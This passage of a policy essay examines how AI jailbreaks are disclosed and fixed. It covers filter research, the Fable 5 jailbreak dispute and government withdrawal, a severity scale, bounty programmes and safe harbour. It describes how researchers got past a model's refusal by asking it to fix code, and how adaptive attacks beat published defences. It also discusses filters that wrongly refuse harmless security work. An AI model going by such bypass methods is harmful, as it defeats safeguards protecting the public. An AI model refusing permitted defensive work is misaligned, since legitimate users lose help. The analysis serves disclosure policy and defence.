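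Blocking a whole class of methods is more valuable than blocking a single one. *Rapid Response* (Alwin Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend, training filters on machine-written variants of a single example of each type of jailbreak. The best filter cut the success rate of the original types of attack by a factor of more than 240, so an attack that had worked 48 per cent of the time would work less than 0.2 per cent of the time. Against variants unlike the examples, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15, which would leave the same attack working about 3 per cent of the time.

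A report with a single example can therefore be very useful. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, and none of the attackers got to study the new filter and try again, as a real attacker would. Even a 3 per cent success rate for attacks offers little protection if someone can make a hundred attempts without losing their account.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of them, the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. In a contest with over 500 participants, people did at least as well as the automated attacks.

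The study shows that a low success rate against old attacks is poor evidence that a fix will last. A company that tests its fix only on the reported jailbreak will nearly always conclude that the fix works. The study doesn't show that every commercial model is equally weak, because it mostly tested single defences from research papers, and a company can combine several with monitoring and account bans.

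Anthropic's classifiers have held up better against attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues (2026), describes a newer version of the filters that the company had tested with outsiders in early 2025. Attackers had found ways past filters that judged the question and the answer separately, so the new version judges them together, as a fix for that whole class of attacks. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak. Even so, the search program that Britain's AI Security Institute described a month later got past filters on Anthropic models.

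### The cost in refused requests

A maker can stop almost any jailbreak by refusing every question on the subject, but then it also turns away students, doctors and researchers who ask for good reasons. So a fix's success rate means little without the number of harmless requests it blocks.

The filters that Anthropic described in 2025 cut the success rate of a set of test jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also raised wrongful refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed about 24 per cent more computing. The 2026 version wrongly refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. The early prototype had already been very hard to break, so the improvement was as much in reducing wrongful refusals as in resisting jailbreaks.

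An embargo is useful even when a maker can respond on the first day. The maker can start with a crude block that stops the attack along with many innocent questions, then narrow it while the method is still private. Anthropic built a new classifier after Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. If the method is already public, the maker has to keep the crude block until a better one is ready, or accept more attacks.

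### Where an embargo can help

When the maker of a hosted model can fix a flaw, a short embargo is well worthwhile. Days or a few weeks should often be enough, because users have nothing to install and attackers can't read the fix. The maker should use part of that time to have the finder try to break the fix, since fixes that fail usually fail against reworded versions of the original attack. If the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, the embargo should last long enough for the slowest company making a serious effort to fix it.

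If the maker of a hosted model can't find a lasting fix, delaying disclosure further does little good. The maker may need a few weeks to set up monitoring or withdraw a feature, but after that the finder can say publicly that the model is vulnerable, without revealing the working prompt.

Delaying disclosure of a serious flaw in an open-weight model is most useful before release, when the maker can still retrain the model, remove dangerous knowledge or decide not to publish the weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, an embargo can give companies that host the model time to add filters, but the maker can't repair the other copies, so keeping the method secret any longer has no clear end point.

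A finder often can't tell at the start whether a jailbreak of a hosted model can be fixed, and the maker may not know either. Giving the maker a deadline a few weeks away is a reasonable way to find out. If the repair blocks new variations by then, the finder can publish with little risk. If each repair has failed within hours, the maker is unlikely to do much better if the finder stays silent for another month.

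## Who judges how serious a jailbreak is: the Fable 5 case

Before anyone sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak, someone has to decide how serious it is. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. Within about a day of hearing about it, the government imposed rules that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models.

### From release to withdrawal

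In April, Anthropic had given a small group of American technology and financial companies access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release to the public. The companies in the programme, Project Glasswing, were supposed to use it to repair their own software before attackers had anything similar. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released a public version less than three months later.

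Anthropic released that version, Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners, but has much stronger safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody objected.

Researchers at Amazon began testing Fable that week. Amazon belongs to Glasswing, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards on disclosure and runs the consultancy Luta Security, read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request and describes it in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and new code in which they had planted others. Fable refused to review the code for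 security issues but agreed to fix it, and the researchers turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the patches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Accounts of who heard about the jailbreak, and when, rest mostly on unnamed sources. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) called the date when Amazon first contacted Anthropic unclear. Three days later, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon had told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the jailbreak and that the officials urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Jassy told Bessent the same day, and reportedly said that the hacking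 abilities of every leading model worried him.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that another unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for its view of Fable. Amazon says only that governments often consult it about security risks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other unnamed companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

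The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

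Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. On 26 June the government eased the controls. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* quotes Lutnick's second letter, which exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again on 1 July with a new filter.

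### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's side on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

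This argument starts from Anthropic's own statement that Mythos was too dangerous to release. Kahn notes that Mythos was also the first model to complete both test ranges that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability. Fable differed from Mythos only in its safeguards, and Amazon had got past some of them within three days. An official who did not yet know how far the bypass went had reason to worry and reason not to rely on Anthropic's reassurance. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

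The jailbreak may not have been the only cause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two rival explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and that it had a long dispute with the administration, which began over limits on how the Pentagon could use its models. Semafor's sources described a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that report is right, the jailbreak may have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes.

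### Anthropic's case, and Moussouris's

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, and said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to everyone.

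Anthropic then ran comparison tests. It says many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

These results are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because the researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted, and a weaker model could find those. Someone would have to try the same request on difficult code with no known flaws to learn whether it would also make Fable find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in the report.

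Anthropic's view also depends on where it draws the line between harmless and harmful requests. Its filters block many requests that are probably harmless so that a harmful one is less likely to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model. It considers a jailbreak minor if the jailbreak only unlocks requests within this margin, and it puts the Amazon technique in this category.

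After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what the filters should stop. It considers fixing simple or already identified flaws benign, and finding flaws that other models can also find low-risk. It considers developing exploits and finding flaws that other models would miss high-risk, and intends to block both. By that list, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was harmless, but the filters apparently should have stopped the one piece of exploit code, even though weaker models would also write it.

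Moussouris denied that there had been a jailbreak. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she called help with this work "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". About a hundred security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories' experience gives their view some weight, but most of them had not seen the report, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had.

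Kahn points out the difficulty with her position. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could make the same innocent-sounding request and use the answer to break in. The harm then depends on whether the attacker could have got the answer elsewhere, so the comparison tests matter more than whether the prompt was defensive.

Moussouris could not act as a neutral referee either, despite her long experience and a seat on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had chosen her, and an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat".

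### What the fix cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report and says it blocks the specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When Fable blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

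The company concedes that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say by how much. It also gives no figure for reworded versions of the technique.

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. Her claim that it can't be fixed looks too strong, since Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but Anthropic's account supports her prediction about defenders. She adds in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that every American AI model maker now feels pressure to block too much, so that the government does not single it out next.

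### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed measure of jailbreak severity. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

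Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | A single flaw | Many different targets or attacks |
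| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Graders start with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise they add up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. They may raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak exposed a single very dangerous flaw, because nobody can block it soon, or because it is worse in combination with another open finding.

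Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that could give an outsider control of a computer. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. In the example, a jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it then, so the capability gain is real and the scoring continues. A technique that worked only on this flaw would score zero for breadth, but graders could still raise the level because a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons to do so.

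If the same jailbreak produced the same answer today, it would be rated CJS-0. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so an attacker would learn nothing from the answer and the capability gain would be zero.

Fable's jailbreak would probably get the same result. Anthropic's tests found no capability gain, so it would not matter how easily someone else could have thought of the request. But the scale might not have ended the dispute in June. Anthropic compared what Fable produced with what attackers could already get, while officials considered what the bypass might open up. The two sides would therefore have disagreed about the first axis, and the scale does not give the decision to an independent party, whereas some later proposals would.

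### When every model can do it

As other models catch up, the capability gain from jailbreaking any one of them falls. Meanwhile, automated search makes jailbreaks easier to discover. Because the scale adds its axes together, a one-point fall in capability gain and a one-point rise in discoverability leave the total unchanged. But the risk has changed, because a technique that a few experts could use to do something new is now one that many people can use to do something ordinary. Once the capability gain reaches zero, discoverability no longer counts.

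Grading a jailbreak as less serious when other models give the same help makes sense for a single company, because fixing its model does little to stop attackers who can get that help elsewhere. Across the industry, though, it can discourage fixes. If five companies' models all help with the same attack, each company can point to the other four and grade its own jailbreak as informational. No company then has a reason to fix its model first, even if fixing all five would make the attack harder. The problem is worse for a jailbreak that works on every company's model, because the help it unlocks on the other models could lower its own score. Graders can avoid that by comparing the result only with what attackers can get without the jailbreak.

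0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older score, from 0 to 10, that does the opposite and rises when a jailbreak affects more vendors and models. The share of tested vendors affected makes up 25 per cent of the score, and the share of models affected makes up another 15 per cent. If six vendors are tested, the vendor share alone gives a jailbreak that works on all six about two points more than one that works on a single vendor. 0DIN's score is a better guide to how many companies a finder needs to warn, while Anthropic's is a better guide to how much attackers would lose if one company fixed the flaw.

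The discoverability axis also conflates secrecy with difficulty. A jailbreak can score zero because a trusted finder is keeping it confidential, or score the maximum because it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A jailbreak that anyone's search program would turn up, but that its first finder has reported privately, fits both descriptions. Scoring it zero because the finder kept it confidential would lower its priority for the maker, even though someone else is likely to find it. It would be safer to score how hard the technique was to find and ignore any promises of confidentiality.

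### A report that can cost a maker its product

If Herrera and Nolan's sources are right, Amazon began as the norm recommends, by telling Anthropic and publishing nothing. But its report reached the government before Anthropic had a fix, and the government, unlike any finder, could stop Anthropic from offering the product.

Someone who finds a software flaw can pressure its maker mainly by threatening to publish it, usually after 45 or 90 days. Anthropic had about a day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the order, and its two best models were unavailable for more than two weeks. Makers now have a strong reason to answer reports quickly, which publication deadlines often didn't give them. They also have a reason to block harmless requests along with harmful ones, and to worry about which outsiders test their models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned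 that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, as Nolan reports.

Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, and give officials earlier access to its most capable models. A company that has just lost its best products has an obvious motive to make such promises, so they are weak evidence of what other companies would do voluntarily.

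A researcher who wants a small repair may hesitate to tell an official if doing so could lead to a shutdown affecting hundreds of millions of people, though a competitor might be less reluctant. An engineer told Herrera and Nolan that even Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched".

Much of this uncertainty arises because officials published no threshold. If they had, Anthropic could have argued that the jailbreak fell below it, and Amazon could have judged in advance what its report might lead to. Amodei himself had argued that government should be able to block a model that third-party assessors find unacceptably dangerous. Rozenshtein, a law professor, contrasts that proposal with the "standardless export letter" that Anthropic received. The letter's legal basis is also doubtful, since the letter required a licence for the models themselves rather than for particular outputs,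 and Harvard Law Review questions whether letting people use a model counts as an export.

### Two ways of reporting to a state

Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Even a finder who tells only the maker therefore sets off a report to the state, usually long before users are safe. The rule, which *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) examines in detail, also bars researchers from releasing code that demonstrates an attack, and from publishing a flaw before there is a patch unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

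The ministry must pass the reports to China's national emergency response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, states in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the spy agency exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups used more previously unknown flaws in the rule's first year, and it considered the rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

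Log4Shell was an early test of the rule. Alibaba Cloud found the flaw and, in line with coordinated disclosure, reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The ministry heard about it from someone else. The Hindu reported that December that the ministry had suspended a threat-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud, to be reviewed after six months. A Chinese finder could reasonably conclude that telling the maker first was risky.

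The American approach is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, verifies them, and helps prioritise repairs and distribute patches. The order also sets up voluntary government testing of new models before release, and states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable and Mythos under separate export rules, which is why one person quoted by Axios called this a "de-facto licensing regime".

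The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake platform, and that officials were still developing a way to share information about flaws without leaks. The clearinghouse relied on a 2015 law that was due to expire in September.

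In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris listed several weaknesses of the clearinghouse. Its central store of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target: "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" It can prevent duplicate work only among its participants, while everyone else keeps searching. Makers also lack people to repair flaws more than they lack reports of them.

The NSA also has uses for unrepaired flaws, so its role raises a concern similar to the one about China. But an American finder can still tell only the maker and publish later, while companies in China must by law tell the ministry too, so the state always gets a head start.

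Gold Eagle may do little for reports like the one that started the Fable dispute, because the order assigns it software vulnerabilities and does not mention jailbreaks. Jassy could raise Amazon's finding with the White House because he was already due to speak to officials there. Few independent researchers would have that opportunity, even with a far more dangerous jailbreak.

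## Whether finders have reason to follow the norm

Outside China, the law seldom requires an independent finder to tell anyone about a flaw. People who report privately and wait to publish do so for money or credit, to stay out of trouble, or to protect somebody. Others see no reason to, and the more people find a flaw, the more likely it is that one of them will publish it at once. If each finder has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, a flaw with ten finders has about a 10 per cent chance of becoming public early, and a flaw with 200 finders has about an 87 per cent chance.

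### What a finder gains and loses

A finder who reports a flaw may earn a bounty, but usually only if they report it first. Anthropic runs a public bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Under its rules of May 2026, only the first of any duplicate reports earns a reward, and flaws with the same cause earn a single bounty. If four people find a flaw with a $10,000 bounty and each is equally likely to report it first, each earns $2,500 on average. They can't see one another's reports, so none of them knows their odds when deciding whether to start.

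A finder who waits also risks losing the credit. If another person finds the flaw every 30 days on average and one in ten of them publishes immediately, a finder who keeps a 90-day embargo has about a one in four chance that someone else will announce the flaw first. At RAND's much lower rate of rediscovery, the chance would be about one in 700.

The maker may also ignore the report, as xAI did with Barton-Cooper's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies do this partly because they fear lawsuits. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's record of its model's risks might help people sue it for negligence. This gives a company a motive not to reply, but nobody has shown that any company stayed silent for that reason, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

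### Free bugs, bounties and lawsuits

In March 2009 Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov, three well-known researchers, announced at a conference in Vancouver that they would give software makers "no more free bugs". They argued that makers paid their own testers but expected outsiders to do the same work for nothing. That week Miller won $5,000 and a laptop in the conference's hacking contest by breaking into Apple's web browser. He had found the flaw before the previous year's contest and saved it to use in this one instead of reporting it, so Apple's customers went without a fix for a year.

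Netscape had offered a bounty in 1995, and Mozilla had paid $500 for serious flaws since 2004. After the protest, bounties spread to the largest companies. Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010, Microsoft offered up to $100,000 for some attack techniques in 2013, and Apple raised its top award to $2 million in 2025. Brokers who sell flaws to governments were bidding for the same work, and in 2015 one offered $1 million for an attack on the iPhone.

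Makers were also suing finders. In 2005 Michael Lynn resigned from his job at a security company to describe a flaw in Cisco's internet routers at the Black Hat conference. Cisco and his former employer sued, and he agreed to a court order not to discuss the flaw again. Three years later Boston's transit authority won a temporary order against three MIT students who planned to speak about its fare cards. The conference had already handed out their slides, and the authority put the students' confidential report into the public court file. Another judge let the order lapse after ten days.

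In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy covers people who test for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and excludes anyone who looks for flaws to extort money. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

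Finders still risk a lawsuit. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a lawsuit accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets, and a judge ordered a published iPhone attack taken offline. A trade-secret claim depends on who owns the work, so a researcher can lose even if publication would have helped users. If the flaw is unpatchable, the order also leaves every affected phone as vulnerable as before.

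### When a report costs almost nothing

Bounties rely on reports taking effort, so that people send one only when they think they have found something. Suppose a maker pays $500 for a real flaw, and a language model can write a plausible report for ten cents. Sending reports is then profitable even if only one in 4,000 earns the bounty. If a volunteer needs half an hour to reject each of the others, finding the one real flaw takes about 2,000 hours of volunteers' time.

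curl, a free program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices, had a similar but less extreme problem. Its bug bounty opened in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15 per cent of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but that the share fell below 5 per cent in 2025. Many of the rest were confidently worded nonsense that people had generated with AI. He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, hoping to remove the motive to send such reports.

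The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that HackerOne runs with money from technology companies, had paid for reports of flaws in curl and other free software. HackerOne stopped taking new submissions in March 2026, and Node.js, a widely used system for running web programs, lost the money for its own bounty as a result. HackerOne gave a different reason from Stenberg's, saying that AI had made flaws easier to find and that open-source projects could no longer repair them as fast as they were found.

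Removing the reward, charging a deposit or demanding proof can discourage nonsense reports. Anthropic's bounty rules require a working demonstration and allow the company to close unproven reports written by a scanner or an AI model. These measures don't help when the reports are correct. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was saying that good reports, most of them written with AI help, had largely replaced the nonsense, and that they came in greater numbers and took up hours of his day.

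People kept reporting flaws to curl after it stopped paying bounties, which suggests that bounties matter less to the norm than Miller and his friends supposed. But a curl flaw looks good on a finder's CV because curl is famous, and finders don't get that benefit from reporting flaws in obscure projects.

Anthropic paces its reports to suit maintainers and aims to have a person review each one before it is sent. A company that wants good relations with hundreds of projects has reason to do this, but someone running a search program for bounty money has much less reason.

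### An aggrieved finder

The RFPolicy of 2000 warned makers that a finder they treated badly would be less patient next time. In April 2026 a researcher using the name Chaotic Eclipse published working code for BlueHammer, an attack on Windows that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The researcher blamed the way Microsoft had handled their earlier dealings. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month, but the researcher published more. The security company Huntress saw attackers using the early releases within about two weeks.

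Barton-Cooper and Gleave count six flaws. They treat the episode as a warning of what happens when makers overreach with legal threats or go back on commitments made in good faith. That may be right, though the public account of the quarrel comes largely from the person with the grievance. Whoever was at fault, Windows users were harmed, and it took only one finder. Microsoft receives reports from a great many researchers, and it could treat nearly all of them well and still face an episode like this.

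### What AI companies offer

AI companies began paying for jailbreaks later than for bugs. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) quoted Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, as saying that earlier bounties had not focused on jailbreaks and that many excluded them. He added that people broadly accepted that every model then in use was "jailbreakable to some extent". A company with such models can't promise to pay for every jailbreak, which may be why later programmes concentrate on universal jailbreaks and the most dangerous subjects.

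OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first applicant to find a single prompt that, in a fresh chat, got the model to answer all five of the programme's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this a continuing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward.

Anthropic's equivalent bug bounty program covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the program is invitation-only so that the company can give timely feedback. In May 2025, the first participants tested filters the company had not yet released.

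The channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which Anthropic opened after the government had forced the model offline, works quite differently.

| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | What a finder may tell others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | $50,000 | Nothing: the agreement for GPT-5.5 covered prompts, outputs, findings and messages |
| Anthropic, weapons | Applicants whom Anthropic invites | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
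| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber | Anyone | None | The findings, once the timing is agreed, and other affected makers at any time |

The closed programmes may pay badly for the work involved, even though the winner is paid well. In Anthropic's two-month test of its prototype filters, a full $15,000 award would have come to only $5 an hour when averaged across everyone who took part. People who enter such contests presumably also want something besides money, such as a reputation, but a confidentiality agreement takes much of that away.

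Finders outside the closed programmes have some ways to report jailbreaks, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have nowhere safe to report one for weapons. Anthropic's public bounty rules exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. Since May 2025, the company has also accepted reports of universal biological-weapons jailbreaks that people come across on social media and other public sites. But an address gives finders little reason to report if nobody promises to answer, pay or credit them.

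### For and against confidentiality

Confidentiality agreements are easier to justify for AI models than for most software. Prompts that expose a flaw can stay useful to attackers after it is fixed, because reworded versions may still work. The model's output may also be dangerous in itself. A recipe for a weapon, for example, is still unsafe to post after the model is updated. An agreement also lets a company show outsiders unreleased safeguards, and gives it some control over the people it has invited to extract dangerous material.

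These reasons justify keeping the prompts and outputs secret, but not hiding that a model failed or that the maker took four months to respond. Both companies' terms require secrecy about those facts too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms as barring disclosure of "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its express consent. They conclude that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

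The terms also make it harder to warn other makers, because a finder who has signed one company's agreement may not be free to tell the others about a jailbreak that also works on their models. Yet Anthropic's general disclosure policy asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them. A finder in the weapons programme would find it hard to reconcile that request with the terms.

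Some finders refuse to sign agreements that restrict what they can publish. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps without being paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite forum users who objected that a participant has no recourse if OpenAI rejects a submission. The finder would then have neither the money nor the right to publish. A few forum comments can't show how many capable people stay away, and the companies haven't published how many apply or drop out.

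Anthropic runs an open channel for cyber jailbreaks, so it could presumably open one for weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk, because the cyber channel appeared just after the Fable dispute. The timing supports them, but there are other reasons to treat the two subjects differently. Many security researchers need to know what a model can do with code, and they have decades of practice in handling such reports. Far fewer people have a defensive use for a method of getting weapon instructions.

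*Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) describes four grades of openness, from programmes that anyone can join to ones that researchers can't see without an invitation. Parsons is a senior executive at Intigriti, which sells such programmes. Few people have the skills to test AI safeguards, which is a reason to invite those who do, but newcomers learn in open programmes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has suggested combining the two approaches by letting anyone take part while giving trusted testers more access.

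Intigriti also reports that bounty platforms now check a finder's identity before accepting a submission to a paid programme, rather than before payment. This will deter some people who send junk, but also anyone who prefers to stay pseudonymous, as many of the best-known finders of jailbreaks do.

### What safe harbour covers

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith under its bounty rules, but it reserves the sole right to decide who qualifies. Finders may not reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission. Anthropic says it fully supports a researcher's right to publish, but it sets no deadline of its own for giving permission and refers finders to HackerOne's general guidelines. When Anthropic is the finder, it gives other makers 30 or 45 days.

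The promise also may not protect people who test for jailbreaks, since the same rules put jailbreaks out of scope. HackerOne has a separate standard promise for AI research that makers can adopt. Its record for Anthropic's older disclosure programme, now closed, shows the general promise in force but leaves the AI entry blank. Someone may simply not have filled it in, but a cautious researcher can't rely on a blank entry for protection.

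The usual penalty for a jailbreaker is probably a closed account, because trying to get harmful answers breaks most companies' terms of use. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that terms against reverse engineering and automatic data collection can also deter legitimate researchers. HackerOne, their company, asked the Justice Department to extend its 2022 policy to good-faith research on AI. The current policy protects the search for security flaws, so an AI company that insists jailbreaks are not security flaws weakens the finder's claim to protection.

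HackerOne also supported a copyright exemption for testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. American copyright law forbids breaking the digital locks on protected works, with exemptions that the Librarian of Congress reviews every three years. One exemption covers security research, but in October 2024 the Librarian declined to add the one for AI testing. The Copyright Office found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change. That seems right, and it suggests that makers' own promises matter more to jailbreakers than copyright law does.

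*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills in seven states, four of them already law. None creates an offence for researchers, and none contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced model. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, typically ones that cause dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. No authorised test does nearly that much harm, but a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Disclose.io, which campaigns for safe harbours, describes this danger to researchers as an inference.

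Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised, so a test that the owner has approved falls outside it. A developer is still free to treat the tester as an attacker. Anthropic lists bug bounties and penetration testing among the uses that Fable 5 should block until the company has better ways to recognise legitimate users. Finders who follow the rules lose access to the best tools, which those with a jailbreak can still use. AI companies refused requests for this kind of work before any of these bills existed, so the laws did not cause the problem, though they may make it harder to fix.

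### Pliny keeps one back

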